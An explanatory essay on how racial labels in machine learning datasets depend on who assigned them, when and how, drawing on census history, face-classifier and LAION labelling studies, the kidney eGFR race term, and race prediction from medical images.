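# Racial labels as ground truth in machine learning data: how they reify race, and how to record who assigned them, when and under what conditions

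## What a racial label records

A racial label is the race or ethnicity value that a dataset holds for a person, an image or a piece of text. Engineers use such labels to train machine learning systems, and auditors use them to check whether a system treats groups differently. Each label comes from a labelling event, in which an assigner picked one category from a list on a particular occasion and for a particular purpose. The assigner may be the person concerned, a relative, an official, a paid annotator or a program. Different labelling events can give the same person different labels, even though the label usually sits in one column next to age and postcode and looks like the same kind of fact.

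Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York whom the sociologist Wendy Roth described in 2016, is dark-skinned with Indigenous features, and some Americans see him as Black. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, a guide for population health researchers by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, quotes his case. On the census he ticks White, because no option on the list fits him and because in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him think of himself as closer to White than to Black. Suppose, going beyond Roth's case, that a sheriff's deputy arrests him and fills in the race field on the booking form after looking at him. The deputy might well enter Black, or Hispanic after hearing his name. Suppose also that a company adds his photograph to a face dataset and pays an annotator to label it. The annotator, with no name or accent to go on, would probably choose Black.

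None of these assigners made a mistake. Salvador reported which box on the list he would choose for himself, the deputy reported how Salvador looked to a stranger in person, and the annotator reported how his face looked in a picture. The problem arises when all three answers are stored in columns headed "race" and somebody merges the files.

### Race as a variable

In supervised learning, engineers train a program on examples for which they already have the answers. Each example has input features, X, and an outcome, Y, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. The program learns to produce a prediction, written Ŷ, that matches Y as often as possible. The values that a project treats as correct when it trains or scores a model are its ground truth. Fairness researchers add a protected attribute, A, which marks group membership: in the simplest case A is 1 for members of one group and 0 for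 everyone else. They can then write fairness as an equation. A model satisfies demographic parity if

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

In words, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so a lender's model that approves half of one group also approves half of the other. Another common definition, equality of opportunity, compares only the people whose true outcome was good (Y = 1), and it uses the same A.

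Anyone who applies these formulas has to choose a source for A, and that choice can decide the result. If 100 applicants tick Black, 100 tick White, and 50 in each group are approved, parity holds. But suppose strangers see ten of the approved applicants who ticked White as Black, as they do Salvador, and the auditor uses observed race instead of the ticked box. The approval rate becomes 60 out of 110 for the Black group (55%) and 40 out of 90 for the White group (44%). The audit now shows a gap of about ten points, although the model's decisions are the same.

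Journalists at ProPublica audited COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. COMPAS did not use race as an input. The journalists took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which sorts people into black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, and had entered "Other" in 343 cases. Researchers argued at length about the audit's statistics. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) points out that they paid very little attention to how the Sheriff's Office had assigned its labels, although every group comparison depended on them.

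### The dimensions of race

Self-identification is a label that the person chose, usually from a list that someone else wrote. Ascription is the assignment of a racial label by another person or an institution. Observed race is a narrower term for the race that another person takes someone to be, based on appearance or other cues. A deputy who goes by looks ascribes an observed race, but a clerk can also ascribe a race from birth records without observing the person.

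Roth's typology divides the ground more finely, and Salvador has a different answer in nearly every row.

| Dimension | What the researcher wants to know | Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | What the person calls their own race, with no list to choose from | Puerto Rican |
| Self-classification | Which box the person ticks on a given list | White |
| Observed race | What other people take the person to be | Black, to some Americans |
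| Reflected race | What the person believes other people see | Hispanic |
| Appearance (phenotype) | Skin colour, features and other visible traits | Dark skin, Indigenous features |
| Ancestry | Where the person's forebears came from | Mixed |

Identity and self-classification are both self-reports, and datasets rarely distinguish between them. A researcher who asks an open question and then recodes "Iranian" or "Puerto Rican" into a standard category has replaced the person's identity with the researcher's own classification. Blank answers can matter too, and Smith and colleagues suggest asking whether someone skipped the question because they did not see themselves on the list.

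Observed race depends on the cues available to the observer. A telephone interviewer judges from accent and vocabulary, and a hospital clerk who never asks patients their race judges from their looks and manner. Researchers who use health records may therefore be analysing observed race without knowing it. Smith and colleagues reviewed population health studies to see which dimension of race each had measured, and found that the great majority gave too little information to tell.

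Appearance is also distinct from race, which matters for face datasets. Benthall and Haynes recount that when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well programs classified gender from photographs, they sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick skin type scale, a dermatologists' classification. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that racial categories are unstable and that looks vary widely within each. Neither race nor skin type can substitute for the other. Several studies have found that, among people identified as Black, schools and courts treat those with lighter skin better, a difference that would not appear in data that recorded only race.

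The choice of dimension can also change a population total by millions. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates that population at 3.1 to 5.2 million in 2024, depending on how it counts ancestry, race and language.

Racialization is sociologists' term for the social process that puts people into racial categories. Reification can follow, when people treat a human-made category as a natural property of those inside it. An analyst reifies race by reading "Black" in the deputy's column and concluding that Salvador is Black by nature.

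### How the census changed its categories and its assigners

The US census is a useful record of how category schemes change because the government had to write its categories down. In 1790 it counted free white males in two age bands, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. IASSIST's *Why data on race and ethnicity are collected in the United States* (2022) explains that the early counts served discriminatory laws and a constitution under which an enslaved person counted as three-fifths of a person for apportioning seats in Congress.

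For a century and a half, census workers called enumerators went from house to house and assigned the racial labels. They judged race by observation, using physical characteristics, social norms, national origin and tribal affiliation, according to *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF. *Counting Race* (Mandapat and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 1800 enumerators had a standard questionnaire but could organise the information as they saw fit.

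In 1890, a census enumerator following the rules would have recorded a person with one Black grandparent and three White ones as "quadroon", a category for people with "one-fourth black blood". The 1900 census had no mixed categories, so it would have counted the same person as Negro. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920. In 1930 officials dropped it for good and applied the one-drop rule, under which any Black ancestry made a person Black. This rule is a pure form of ascription because it could override both what the enumerator saw and what the person said.

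The census reversed its classification of Mexican Americans more quickly. It classified them as White before 1930, introduced a Mexican category in 1930, and classified them as White again by 1940, after an organised movement campaigned against the new category. A dataset that joins the 1920, 1930 and 1940 counts would show a group appearing and vanishing within twenty years solely because the census changed its categories.

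In the middle of the twentieth century, the Census Bureau began to let respondents identify their own race. They had to choose from a list the single race they identified with most closely, or their father's race if they were unsure. From 2000 they could choose more than one. By then the official purpose of the race questions had also changed, and agencies defended the questions as a way to enforce civil rights law.

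Officials still influence how the census records race when people identify their own. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people with two or more races in the census rose from 9 million (2.9%) to 33.8 million (10.2%). Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of that rise to changes in question design, coding and processing. The Bureau codes what a person writes on the form before storing it, so the stored label may differ from the person's answer.

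### The federal standard in late 2026

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the racial categories for all federal data in its Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. OMB (2024) issued the current version in March 2024, replacing one from 1997. It calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The seven minimum categories are six carried over from earlier practice (White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native) and one added in 2024, Middle Eastern or North African. Agencies must ask about race and ethnicity in one combined question and let people choose more than one answer. The same format applies when a proxy answers for someone, so a label in federal data is not necessarily the person's own choice.

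The revision changes people's labels even when the people themselves have not changed. A person of Iranian descent counted as White under the 1997 scheme and fits the Middle Eastern or North African category under the 2024 scheme. The 1997 scheme asked about Hispanic ethnicity in a separate question, so Salvador also had to choose a race. Under the 2024 scheme he can tick Hispanic or Latino, add Puerto Rican, and stop there, because OMB accepts a single selection as a complete answer.

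Whether he will get the chance is unclear. The 2024 standard remains in force, as OMB (2025) confirmed when it extended the deadline for federal data collections to comply from March to September 28, 2029. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their action plans, without changing the other deadlines. In the Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation*, officials said they were preparing to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, and in the 2030 census. But a Bureau notice of May 11, 2026 reversed the plan for the survey, which will use the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

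The 2030 census may have no race question. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would bar race and ethnicity questions from the form. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count "should be colorblind" and that race is immaterial to it. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), nearly 150,000 comments were filed by the November 2 deadline, and most opposed the rule. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal.

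The federal government would still have race data after the change, because the Bureau could draw on existing government records and keep asking about race in other surveys. It already combines records to determine people's race when it works with administrative data. Contreras notes that the Bureau has not explained whether that method would replace people's own answers in 2030. If it did, the assigner would change again, from the respondent to an agency matching files. Anyone building a dataset now can no longer infer the category scheme from the year of collection, because two federal sources from 2027 could use different lists.

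### Benthall and Haynes's argument

Benthall and Haynes, writing mainly about the category Black in the United States, derive a rule for handling data from this kind of history. They start from the claim that race is a political system of ranked categories, which people attach to differences between bodies but which does not consist of those differences. As evidence, they cite two Supreme Court cases. In 1922 the Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man who had studied at the University of California, on the ground that he was not Caucasian. In 1923 it applied a different test and also denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, who counted as Caucasian but, the Court held, was not white.

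Benthall and Haynes argue that race, as a political category, is ascribed to people based on their looks, social class, ancestry and the categories used where they live. For example, someone of European descent who moves from Latin America to the United States becomes Hispanic on arrival, although their looks and ancestry have not changed. Even people who identify their own race choose among the categories their society offers.

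They therefore argue that a racial label reports "a particular event at a time, place, and context", and that an engineer who treats it as ground truth about a quality of the person misreads it. They say every racial classification in a system's input data should carry a note of who made it, when, and under what circumstances. Without the note, they argue, even a project meant to fight racism risks reifying race. They also expect the notes to help with analysis. For instance, knowing whether a one-drop rule was in effect helps explain a dataset's mix of labels. Their rule for recording labels is part of a larger theory, in which segregation and racial categories keep reproducing each other, and of a proposal to replace the categories in fairness work.

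Their warning about ground truth needs a qualification, because a label can be good ground truth for a narrow claim. Salvador did tick White, and an auditor who wants to know whether shop staff treat customers who look Black worse than others should take observed race as the correct value. The error is moving from a narrow claim to a general one about what Salvador is. An analyst without a record of the labelling event cannot tell which narrow claim the label supports.

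Much of the argument consists of three claims about society: race is a ranking, people acquire it by ascription, and storing bare labels helps keep the ranking in place. The census and the court cases support the first two fairly well, at least for the United States. The third is a causal claim about the effects of datasets, and Benthall and Haynes argue for it from history and sociology, without an experiment. The rule about annotation requires only that labels come from a process, that different processes can give one person different labels, and that users must know which process produced a label to interpret it. These are ordinary premises about measurement, like those a laboratory accepts when it records which instrument produced a reading.

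A reader can reject the wider theory and still record who assigned each label, when and under what conditions. Someone who thinks race is fundamentally a matter of ancestry has a strong reason to want these notes, because they would separate labels taken from family records from labels a deputy assigned at a glance. The notes would also be useful in a dispute that Benthall and Haynes mention. A study by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that people's racial classification shifted after events such as imprisonment or going on welfare, and critics attributed the shifts to measurement error. If the critics are right, the labels contain mistakes, and an analyst will need to know who made each entry and when in order to find them.

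## How treating race as an intrinsic feature entrenches categories in models

Benthall and Haynes argued that storing bare racial labels helps keep racial categories in place, but they did not test this with an experiment. Other researchers have since tested parts of the claim. The evidence is strongest where a label enters a model directly. This happens when a classifier imitates the people who assigned the labels, when one program's guesses serve as the correct answers for another, and when a formula multiplies a medical result by a number that depends on race. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that decisions based on labels reinforce the inequality that gives the labels their meaning.

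### Classifiers learn their annotators' rules

An annotator who picks a racial category for a photograph usually follows unwritten rules of thumb, and a classifier trained on thousands of such choices learns to imitate them. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, used this imitation to compare datasets. If each classifier stands in for the annotators of one dataset, showing the same face to several classifiers tests whether those annotators would have agreed.

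Khan and Fu chose four face datasets that researchers use to test computer vision systems for racial bias: BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW. All four sort people into Black, White, Asian and South Asian, with small differences in wording. For each dataset, they trained a classifier of the same standard design on 80% of the faces, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other three datasets.

| Training dataset | Faces | People | Accuracy on its own held-out faces | Average accuracy on the other three | Relative change |
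|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% | −20.0% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −5.5% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% | −5.4% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% | −13.1% |

Every classifier was less accurate, on average, on other datasets than on the one it was trained on. But all of them did far better than guessing among four categories would, so the datasets share many of the same rules for assigning race. The size of each drop is harder to interpret. BFW contains only 800 people, and its classifier may have done poorly on other datasets because it was trained on so few faces. Some datasets also contain faces that are easier to classify. The FairFace classifier, for example, scored higher on RFW (87.0%) than on FairFace itself.

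Khan and Fu therefore also measured how far the four classifiers agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for comparing several annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree, averaged over all faces, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Four classifiers make six pairs, so if three of them label a face White and one labels it South Asian, three of the six pairs agree and the face scores 0.5. If the average over all faces were 0.85 and chance agreement were 0.25, kappa would be 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the classifiers agree no more than they would by chance.

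Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, about 0.65 for South Asian and about 0.62 for White. In individual datasets, it was as high as 0.90 for Black faces in RFW and as low as 0.44 for White faces in FairFace. In LAOFIW, it was almost the same for Black and White faces.

The disagreements were also concentrated on particular people. BFW and RFW hold several photographs of each person, and Khan and Fu found that the classifiers agreed about some people in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others. If bad lighting or odd angles were to blame, most people would have one or two disputed pictures. Salvador, who ticks White but looks Black to some Americans, might well be one of the people the classifiers would repeatedly disagree about.

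To find out who those people were, Khan and Fu collected 298 more faces by hand from eight ethnic groups. For each category, they chose two groups that live far apart within the region it loosely refers to.

| Category for the region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian: 0.89 (46 faces) | Ethiopian: 0.58 (49 faces) |
| White | Icelandic: 0.94 (27 faces) | Sardinian: 0.49 (36 faces) |
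| Asian | Korean: 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino: 0.47 (32 faces) |
| South Asian | Bengali: 0.70 (47 faces) | Balochi: 0.35 (27 faces) |

Khan and Fu inferred from this pattern that the categories encode stereotypes. The classifiers agreed less about Ethiopians than about Gambians, which would be unexpected if Black people were simply easier to classify. Khan and Fu think the high score for Black instead reflects a narrow idea of what a Black person looks like, common to all four datasets.

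One other explanation, which Khan and Fu raise themselves, is a shortage of relevant photographs. Most of the African diaspora in the United States has roots in West or Central Africa, so a dataset drawn mainly from American pictures may contain hardly any Ethiopians. The classifiers would then disagree because none of them had been trained on similar faces, even if the annotators would have agreed on every label.

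Khan and Fu tried to rule this out by splitting each dataset into thirds and training a classifier on each third. In most cases, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, by 3% to 9% on average, despite having a third of the data. They took this as evidence of conflicting rules. But the test does not separate the annotators' rules from the choice of pictures, because three samples of one dataset also share its gaps. If FairFace had few Ethiopians, every third of it would have few, and the three classifiers might make the same mistakes about them.

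For some groups, low agreement may only mean that the right category was missing. Baloch people live in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, but a classifier has to choose from the four categories the datasets share, and none of them is Middle Eastern. The samples are also small, and the pictures came from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photographers, which could differ from group to group. Kappa also depends on how one sets the level of chance agreement, which is awkward in a group where almost everyone should get the same label. Khan and Fu warn that the scores mean little in absolute terms and compare them only with each other.

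The study shows fairly well that categories with the same name are not interchangeable, and that the disagreements follow ethnic lines. The stereotype explanation is plausible but unproven. Whichever cause is right, people using the data face much the same practical problem. A company that reports equal accuracy on "Black" and "White" faces in such a dataset has said very little about how its product works for Ethiopians or Sardinians. Adding faces to balance the four categories might not help, because the new faces could come from the same few groups.

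Khan and Fu also describe how classifiers could spread reified racial categories. A classifier applies its annotators' rules wherever somebody installs it, including in countries where people draw racial lines differently. Khan and Fu argue that this is a form of cultural export from the wealthy countries that produce most datasets, but they don't measure it.

### Machine labels become the next dataset's truth

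Human annotators are too slow and expensive for the largest datasets, so researchers increasingly use programs to assign racial labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million pictures of people by race or ethnicity. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, which developers have used to train image generators and other models. Nobody had been able to check its racial make-up in full, and Girrbach and colleagues wanted to trace the sources of the models' biases.

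They worked in stages:

1. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms that they had matched to seven categories, and sampled a million pictures of people for each category.
2. They asked three multimodal models (programs that handle both pictures and text) to choose each person's race from a list that included an "unclear" option.
3. They kept a picture only if all three models gave the same answer and that answer matched the category of the search term.
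4. They drew 25,000 of the surviving pictures from each category, added 25,000 "unclear" ones, and used most of this set to train a new classifier.
5. They ran the new classifier on everyone in LAION-400M whose picture was large enough.

The third stage turned the outputs of three programs into ground truth and removed most of the candidates. It kept 335,004 of the million candidates for Black (33.5%) but only 26,809 of the million for Latino (2.7%).

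Many of the pictures were rightly rejected, since a caption that mentions Mexico may belong to a picture of a Canadian tourist. Others were rejected because of the search terms. Girrbach and colleagues followed a United Nations list of regions and matched the Caribbean to Latino, so Haiti and Jamaica counted as Latino search terms. If a caption mentioned Jamaica and all three models labelled the person Black, the label did not match the search term and the picture was rejected. But the rule also discards anyone on whom the models disagree, and that probably matters most for Latinos, whom human annotators also often confuse with other groups.

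Suppose a caption describes Salvador as Hispanic. One model labels his picture Latino, another labels it Black, and a third labels it "unclear". Because the models disagree, his picture is left out of the training data. The new classifier then learns what Latinos look like only from pictures that all three models labeled Latino, and a later user couldn't tell from the finished labels that people like him were missing.

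The filter also makes the classifier's test results look better. The classifier reached 87% accuracy and did slightly better on Latino than on White, but the test pictures had passed through the same filter, so the score mainly measures how well it reproduces the labels of easy cases. Girrbach and colleagues ran a harder check by asking two people to label 648 pictures. Cohen's kappa, a version of the statistic for two annotators, was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 on average between them and the classifier. By this measure, the classifier agreed with people about observed race nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The two people's agreement was probably inflated, though, because the classifier's labels had determined which pictures they saw.

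Girrbach and colleagues used these labels in their audit and found that people labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures whose captions contained crime-related words as in the dataset as a whole. People labelled Black were 51% more common in those pictures. Machine labels are a reasonable choice for studying how the web portrays people who look a certain way, because the relevant measure is observed race. However, the classifier may partly rely on clothing and setting. If it tends to label people Middle Eastern because of a headscarf or a military scene, some of the association comes from the labelling.

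Girrbach and colleagues themselves warn that automatic labelling could turn passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth for future AI systems". They release the racial labels only on request, for research. They also tried to measure how much racial bias carries over from LAION-400M to models trained on it, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions paired the relevant words with pictures of non-white people.

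In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign racial labels to generated faces of people who don't exist. They gave three image generators 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", and produced 100 images for each. Gemini labelled each face White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and the researchers compared the totals with US census data. On a sample of 300 images, agreement (kappa) was 0.786 between two members of the team and 0.715 on average between them and Gemini. For Hispanic it was only 0.463, partly because Gemini often chose Hispanic for faces that the team members had labelled White.

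One of the generators, Imagen 4 Fast, appeared to produce too many Hispanic faces for prompts that named a place, but Gemini's habit could account for some of the excess. The comparison also mixes two dimensions of race, because most census labels come from self-identification while Gemini's labels record observed race. A generated person has no identity to report. Mucher and colleagues accept that such images have "no possible ground truth" and used the labels only for an audit.

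Girrbach and colleagues thus document one full cycle, in which three programs' answers trained a new classifier that produced 200 million new labels. Categories will probably narrow a little each time someone trains a model on the unanimous cases, but this remains a prediction because neither study examined later models trained on the labels.

### A race term in a medical formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is roughly the volume the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. An equation from 2009 known as CKD-EPI, which many US laboratories adopted, had this form:

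eGFR = (a figure based on creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

A patient's creatinine, age and sex might give a kidney function estimate of 18. If the hospital has recorded the patient as Black, the formula multiplies this by 1.159, giving 20.9. In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney once the figure falls to 20 or below. The patient would already qualify without the Black label, but with it has to get sicker first.

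The multiplier lowered the effective threshold for Black patients from 20 to 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20. A Black patient whose kidney function was falling by two points a year would therefore lose about 16 months of waiting time.

The number 1.159 came from group averages. In the studies behind the equation, participants recorded as Black tended to have more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same directly measured kidney function, so adding a race term made the equation fit the data better. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, since muscle produces creatinine, but the equation did not include muscle mass. It applied the average difference to every patient labeled Black, as though the difference were part of being Black.

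It also did not account for the labelling event. Many laboratories did not know a patient's race, so they printed two results, one marked for African American patients, and the doctor chose between them. From the same blood test, a doctor who went by looks might have picked the higher figure for Salvador, while one who went by his census answer would have picked the lower.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version of CKD-EPI with no race term. Its developers refitted the whole equation using only creatinine, age and sex, rather than just deleting the race multiplier. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function. In 2022 the US transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates to decide who qualifies for the waiting list, and later required them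 to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed.

The new creatinine equation, which drops the race term, slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients on average and slightly overestimates it in others. An underestimate can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or withhold it. These errors were a reason to keep the term, but measuring kidney function more accurately is a better response. Testing for cystatin C helps with that without anyone having to decide the patient's race.

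A racial label's effect on a model's output is easiest to verify when it is written into the formula, because anyone with a calculator can reproduce it.

### Decisions that feed back into the labels

Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle on a much larger scale. Institutions and other people ascribe racial categories to individuals. Society then sorts those individuals into different neighbourhoods, schools and social circles, where they have different opportunities and end up with different incomes and records. People take these differences as a sign of what each race is like and ascribe the categories again.

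A model could join this cycle at the sorting stage. For example, a lender might have 100 Black and 100 White loan applicants, all of whom would repay. Its model, trained on older and more unequal data, approves 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White ones. Only people who receive a loan can build a repayment record, so a year later the lender's files contain 60 White borrowers with clean records and only 40 Black ones. The next model is then trained on new data in which race appears to go with creditworthiness. This can happen even if the lender deletes the race column, because addresses and job histories carry much of the same information.

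Evidence supports some links in the cycle. Benthall and Haynes cite Raj Chetty and colleagues' finding that Black children in the United States are less likely than White children to move up in income and more likely to move down. The gap remained among children who lived on the same block and whose parents had similar wealth and education, and it came entirely from differences among men. For the link from outcomes back to labels, Benthall and Haynes cite a Hungarian study in which people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were short of money. Saperstein and Penner's American findings also support this link, although critics attribute them to measurement error.

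Facebook's labels helped with the sorting. The company inferred users' "ethnic affinity" from the pages and posts they engaged with, and let advertisers choose their audience by it. Facebook insisted that affinity was not race. ProPublica showed that advertisers could use it to keep Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from seeing housing advertisements, which federal law forbids, and Facebook withdrew the feature. Other researchers then found that advertisers could discriminate without it. The episode shows that a label can give landlords a new way to sort people, but not that anyone's neighbourhood changed as a result.

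Nobody has yet traced the whole cycle through a machine learning system, from stored labels to decisions, to more segregation, to firmer racial categories. Benthall and Haynes call their diagram of the cycle an over-simplification. They also propose a system that would look for segregated groups without racial labels, and describe its effect on racial politics as a hypothesis that would need extensive testing, perhaps over many years. Claims about the effect of ordinary labelled datasets should be just as cautious, because racial inequality persisted for centuries without machine learning and it would be hard to isolate what a race column adds.

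### Race prediction from medical images

All of this depends on the view that a racial label records a social event. The strongest evidence against that view seems to come from radiology, where models can predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray. This can make race look like a fact about the body.

In the best-known study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict racial labels from chest X-rays, using three large collections that covered more than 200,000 patients. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For the label Black, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The models scored between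 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and above 0.9 on patients from a different one. Models also predicted racial labels from chest CT scans, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 for whole scans, and from mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation of how the models predicted race. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance (AUC 0.55). Diagnoses reached 0.61 at most, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The models could still predict race after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, and even from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on data in which diseases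 were equally common in each group. Part of that fall may come from a smaller training set, because balancing data usually means discarding some of it.

Gichoya and colleagues used self-reported race from hospital datasets as their ground truth, and defined race as a social, political and legal construct. The three chest X-ray collections listed race as unknown for 15%, 28% and 7.5% of patients. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently, and Native American patients because there were too few. The models therefore had to separate Asian, Black and White patients after many of the people who fit those categories least well had been removed. The study would have excluded Salvador if his hospital had recorded him as Hispanic, and would have treated White as the correct answer if it had recorded him as White.

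High accuracy on the remaining patients is a real finding, but it does not show that race is intrinsic. Ancestry affects both people's bodies and the racial label they get, so some physical traits will be more common in one labelled group than in another. Living conditions, work and medical care also affect the body. A model can combine many weak clues like these into a confident prediction. Khan and Fu point out that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. If so, two models, one trained on American labels and one on Brazilian labels, could both score well and still disagree about the same X-ray. Each would have learned how its own country's categories correlate with bodies and circumstances, so neither score would show that one country's categories were the natural ones.

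Later work found that some of the clues have little to do with anatomy. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on more than half a million heart ultrasound videos from two hospital systems in California. The models predicted sex and age well but race only moderately. A model trained at Stanford reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 for race when tested at the other hospital system.

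Duffy and colleagues then deliberately changed the mix of patients in the training data. When men and women were equally common among White and non-White patients, the AUC for race was 0.57. As they raised the share of men among the White patients and of women among the non-White patients, the AUC rose towards 0.84. The model could use sex as a shortcut for predicting race, while learning little about race itself. Changing the share of White patients had almost no effect on how well the models predicted sex or age.

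This is good evidence that race prediction can depend on confounders, other traits that correlate with race in a particular dataset. It does not fully explain the X-ray results, where predictions were far more accurate and remained accurate across hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues had tested age, sex and disease and found that these factors could not account for the models' performance.

More recent studies suggest that models detect race partly from how staff take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier research which found that technical settings such as view position contribute a great deal to race detection in chest X-rays. View position is the direction from which the X-ray is taken, and it often depends on whether the patient can stand. Gichoya and colleagues had found that their models still worked when all the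 images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, but this does not rule out view position, which can vary between patients on the same machine. *RadDiff* (2026) introduces a program that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ, and uses it to compare X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White or Asian. It concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. Such a program is good at suggesting which features the classifier might be using, but to prove it, researchers would have to change those features and see whether the predictions change, as Duffy and colleagues did with sex and age.

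Such clues also exist outside images. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's recorded race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A reading depends partly on the device that takes it. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so their readings can contain information about skin colour that nobody meant to collect.

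Researchers can inspect the inside of a language model to see what it associates with a racial group. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) examined three open language models and found that information about race was spread over many internal units. Some units corresponded to the names of groups, and others to countries, languages or common Chinese surnames. Several units linked to Native Americans corresponded to words about colonialism. When clinical notes hinted at a patient's background without naming a race, the units linked to White patients were associated with Russia and Moscow. These associations look much more like a record of how people write about groups than like the detection of a natural property. Altering selected units changed some of the models' biased predictions but left many in place.

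In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the term "conceptual overfitting" for cases where developers force a complex concept to fit whatever data are convenient, then treat the model's success as a discovery about the concept. A model that predicts "Black" from an X-ray has matched the entries in a hospital's race column. Concluding that the model has detected race in the body assumes that the column already contained a fact about the body, which is the point in dispute.

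Race prediction could still be harmful. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a diagnostic model could pick up race unnoticed and treat groups differently, and they cite earlier studies in which models missed disease more often in Black patients. Their study did not test whether race recognition caused those errors. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reviews more reassuring research. Models trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that they hardly used it as a shortcut. The gaps in diagnosis also tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and how common each disease was. A hospital would still have to check its own model, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend that image datasets include self-reported race where possible so that auditors can make such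 checks.

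## Deciding whether a dataset needs racial labels, and of what kind

A hospital needs racial labels to find out whether its X-ray model misses more disease in Black patients. But using the labels repeats the racial categories in another database, and a later user may mistake the entries for facts about the patients' bodies. Benthall and Haynes call this a dilemma, because a system that ignores race reproduces racial inequality, while one that uses racial labels, even to make outcomes fairer, reifies race.

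The evidence for the two harms is uneven. COMPAS did not use race, and ProPublica could expose its unequal error rates only because the sheriff's office had labelled the defendants by race. Reusing racial categories clearly does harm when a formula contains a race term, but the harm is much less certain when an auditor keeps the labels separate from the model and uses them only for testing. This favours collecting labels for audits if no less intrusive method would answer the same question.

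### The case for counting and the case against

Missing racial labels can hide which groups are most vulnerable, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but local and state agencies frequently left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve write in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that this largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. They also describe a pattern in industry in which a company releases a system, users expose a glaring failure, and the company patches it. Google, for instance, simply removed the "gorilla" tag from its photo software after it had been applied to Black users' pictures. A test on photographs labelled by race might have caught the error before release.

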